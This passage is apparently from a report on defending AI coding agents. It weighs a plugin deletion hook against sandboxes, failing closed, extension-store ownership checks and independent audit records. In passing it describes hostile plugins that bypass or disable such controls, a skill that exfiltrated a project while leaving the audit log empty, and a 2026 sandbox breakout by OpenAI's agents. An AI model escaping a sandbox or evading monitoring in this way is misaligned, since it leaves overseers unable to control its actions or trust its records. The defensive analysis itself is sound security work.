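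Publishers can limit the damage from a stolen account by letting fewer people publish. Extension.js' *Chrome credentials* warns that a credential for publishing one extension also works for every other extension from the same publisher. *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026) reports that Google now offers separate roles, so an employee who only needs to see usage figures no longer needs permission to release updates. The maker of a safety plugin could go further and publish it from an account used for nothing else.

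### Checks on ownership transfers

Owners of WordPress plugins with fewer than 10,000 users can transfer them without asking anyone. For larger plugins, the owner must email the plugin team a reason. *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner* says that most requests go through without issue, but the team may delay or refuse one if the plugin is critical to WordPress.org or if the request might not have come from the real owner. This review can stop a thief, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a sale like that of Essential Plugin, because the owners wanted to sell.

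Microsoft's staff review each transfer in the Edge store and ask both sides to confirm it, which takes about three weeks. But according to Microsoft's *Transfer ownership of an extension*, the store keeps showing the old owner's name until the new owner publishes an update. A company watching the store page would learn about the transfer only when that update came out, and the update might be malicious.

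WordPress.org tells people who take over a plugin to review all its code and name the new owner in its description, according to *Take Over an Existing Plugin*. A dishonest buyer can ignore both instructions. Browsers could notify users when an extension changes owners, but as of March 2024 none did, according to Chipp.in. Chipp.in describes an extension called Under New Management that does this by checking whether a publisher's name, website or email address has changed.

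Notice of a sale is useful even if the buyer is honest. WP Tavern describes how WP User Avatar, a plugin with 400,000 users, became a full membership system overnight. If a new owner turned the deletion plugin into a general productivity tool, the company could lose that safety control without anyone meaning harm.

Stores would probably benefit most from manually reviewing the first release after a change of ownership. LayerX found that hostile functions appeared immediately after extensions changed owners, and Essential Plugin's first release under its new account contained hostile code. This would be far less work than manually reviewing every update. However, attackers who knew about the policy could wait until the second release to add hostile code, and there is no published trial of this approach.

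### What a company can do with extensions

*Browser Extensions*, a blog post by a Microsoft product manager writing in a personal capacity, advises companies to block risky permissions and, if they can, any extension not on an approved list. It also suggests running an internal store, where updates arrive only after the company's experts have reviewed them.

At the company with 1,000 machines, an approved list would keep out many of the plugins that might interfere with the deletion hook. Forced installation would stop employees from switching the hook off. An internal store would let the security team inspect a new owner's release before any employee ran it. None of these measures would help if the agent deleted a folder in a way the hook doesn't cover.

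This advice is sensible, but nobody seems to have compared companies that follow it with similar companies that don't, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The main drawback of reviewing updates is the staff time it takes. Wilkins reports that the median customer of his security company uses 30 different browser extensions, and some use over 3,000. A company can use automated comparisons to decide which updates to read first. Wilkins's narrowest alert rule flagged about 9% of updates and caught four of the five known attacks. The rule that caught all five flagged far more updates. A company with ten agent plugins may not need such rules, because one person could read every update.

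### Enforcement outside the plugin

Suppose the company runs its agent in an operating-system sandbox that lets it change files in one project folder but only read the rest of the disk. The operating system applies this limit to every program the agent starts. If a test script tries to delete the finance folder, the deletion fails, even though the hook only received a request to run some tests. It would also fail if the employee had turned the hook off. The agent can still delete anything inside the project folder, so the hook is needed there.

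Running the agent under a separate user account protects the control's own files. Li and colleagues similarly recommend making configuration files read-only while the agent works and asking the user to confirm any change. They expect this to cause little disruption, since few skills have a legitimate reason to change those files.

A network gateway checks traffic as it leaves the machine, so it could block deletions in online storage or stop a hostile hook from sending the company's files to an unknown server. It can't stop an agent or a hook from deleting a local folder. Claude Code's hooks run outside the agent's sandbox, so a hostile hook could delete local files unless the company confined it separately.

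These measures can get in the way of ordinary work. Li and colleagues point out that strict sandboxing doesn't work for skills that need to read and write files across many projects. Network filtering works best when each skill comes with a list of the sites it needs, but the standard for skills doesn't require frameworks to enforce these lists. If the sandbox blocks too much, employees will press for exceptions, each of which gives the agent another place where it can delete files.

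Li and colleagues based their recommendations on an analysis of how skills work and how past attacks happened. They didn't measure how many incidents the recommended measures prevent. The 2026 breakout by OpenAI's agents shows that sandboxes can fail too.

### Refusing to act without an answer

A sandbox limits the damage when the hook is missing. The framework can also fail closed, which makes a disabled control visible but doesn't help against a bypassed or subverted one.

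If the hook doesn't respond, the framework can't easily determine which commands to refuse. It has lost the component that distinguishes deletions from other commands, so it may have to stop every command. If the hook failed on 2% of 1,000 machines each day, 20 employees a day would find that their agent couldn't run anything. Their complaints would be useful to the security team, but managers might respond by asking the team to make the hook optional.

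A less disruptive version would make the whole disk read-only to the agent until the hook responded again. The agent could still search files, explain code and draft a plan, but it couldn't delete anything on the disk. This combination is a suggestion, and no published trial has tested it. The company would also need to maintain a running sandbox that didn't depend on the plugin.

### An independent record that the control ran

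To find out whether the hook is checking the deletions it should, the security team needs a record that neither the agent nor the plugin can alter. A sandbox or a refusal does not provide this information.

An ordinary log of the agent's activity may not be enough. In February 2026 the security company Mitiga published a test skill that sent a developer's entire project to an outside server, and Li and colleagues report that the audit log was empty afterwards. They argue that monitors also need a description of what a skill should read and send, to compare with its behaviour.

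The deletion hook is easier to check because its job is narrow. The framework could send a central server each of the hook's answers, the employee's response, and a digest of the hook's code. Separately, the operating system could report each folder that the agent's programs delete. If the operating system reports 400 deletions in a week but the server has approvals for only 380, the team knows that 20 happened without a recorded approval and which machines to examine.

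This comparison can reveal both disabled and bypassed controls, but only on machines where the agent deletes something. Daily test calls cover the other machines. The digest reveals unapproved code, but not a hostile release that the team approved by mistake.

The small *Rebuild Dossier* experiment is the most direct evidence that such records are worth keeping, and Cyberhaven planned a similar outside check after it was attacked. Neither shows how well a full system would work across 1,000 machines. The records would contain sensitive information, such as folder names and employees' decisions, so the company would have to protect them and limit who can read them.

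### The case for keeping the plugin

These outside measures take time to set up, while a company can write and install a simple deletion hook in a day. The hook is worth having if it prevents even a few mistakes while the company works out which programs a sandbox would break.

Customers can also inspect plugins, which they can't do with many built-in controls. They can read a ten-line hook, for example, but not the AI classifier that decides which actions Claude Code blocks. Outsiders can inspect public code too. Wordfence found the hostile code in Advanced Responsive Video Embedder, whose source was public, much sooner than the hostile code in ShapedPlugin's paid releases, which were not in the public directory. Openness probably helped, though two cases are too few to prove that it made the difference.

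One advantage of building a control into the main program is that it can keep working when the rules for extensions change. The Brave browser has built-in ad blocking that uses the same community filter lists as ad-blocking extensions, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). Brave's users therefore kept their ad blocking when Google changed its rules for extensions. But they depend on Brave to keep the feature working.

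Vendors can also weaken or disable a control by accident. Anthropic reserves certain marketplace names to prevent others from impersonating its official marketplaces, and in one version of Claude Code it added "healthcare" to the list. If a hospital had already used that name for its own marketplace, the marketplace would have stopped loading after the update until someone re-added it under a different name.

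The change to auto mode in 2026 affected many more people. A company that relied on Claude Code's ordinary prompts would have lost many of those prompts, while a company with the deletion hook would still have had a person deciding on deletions.
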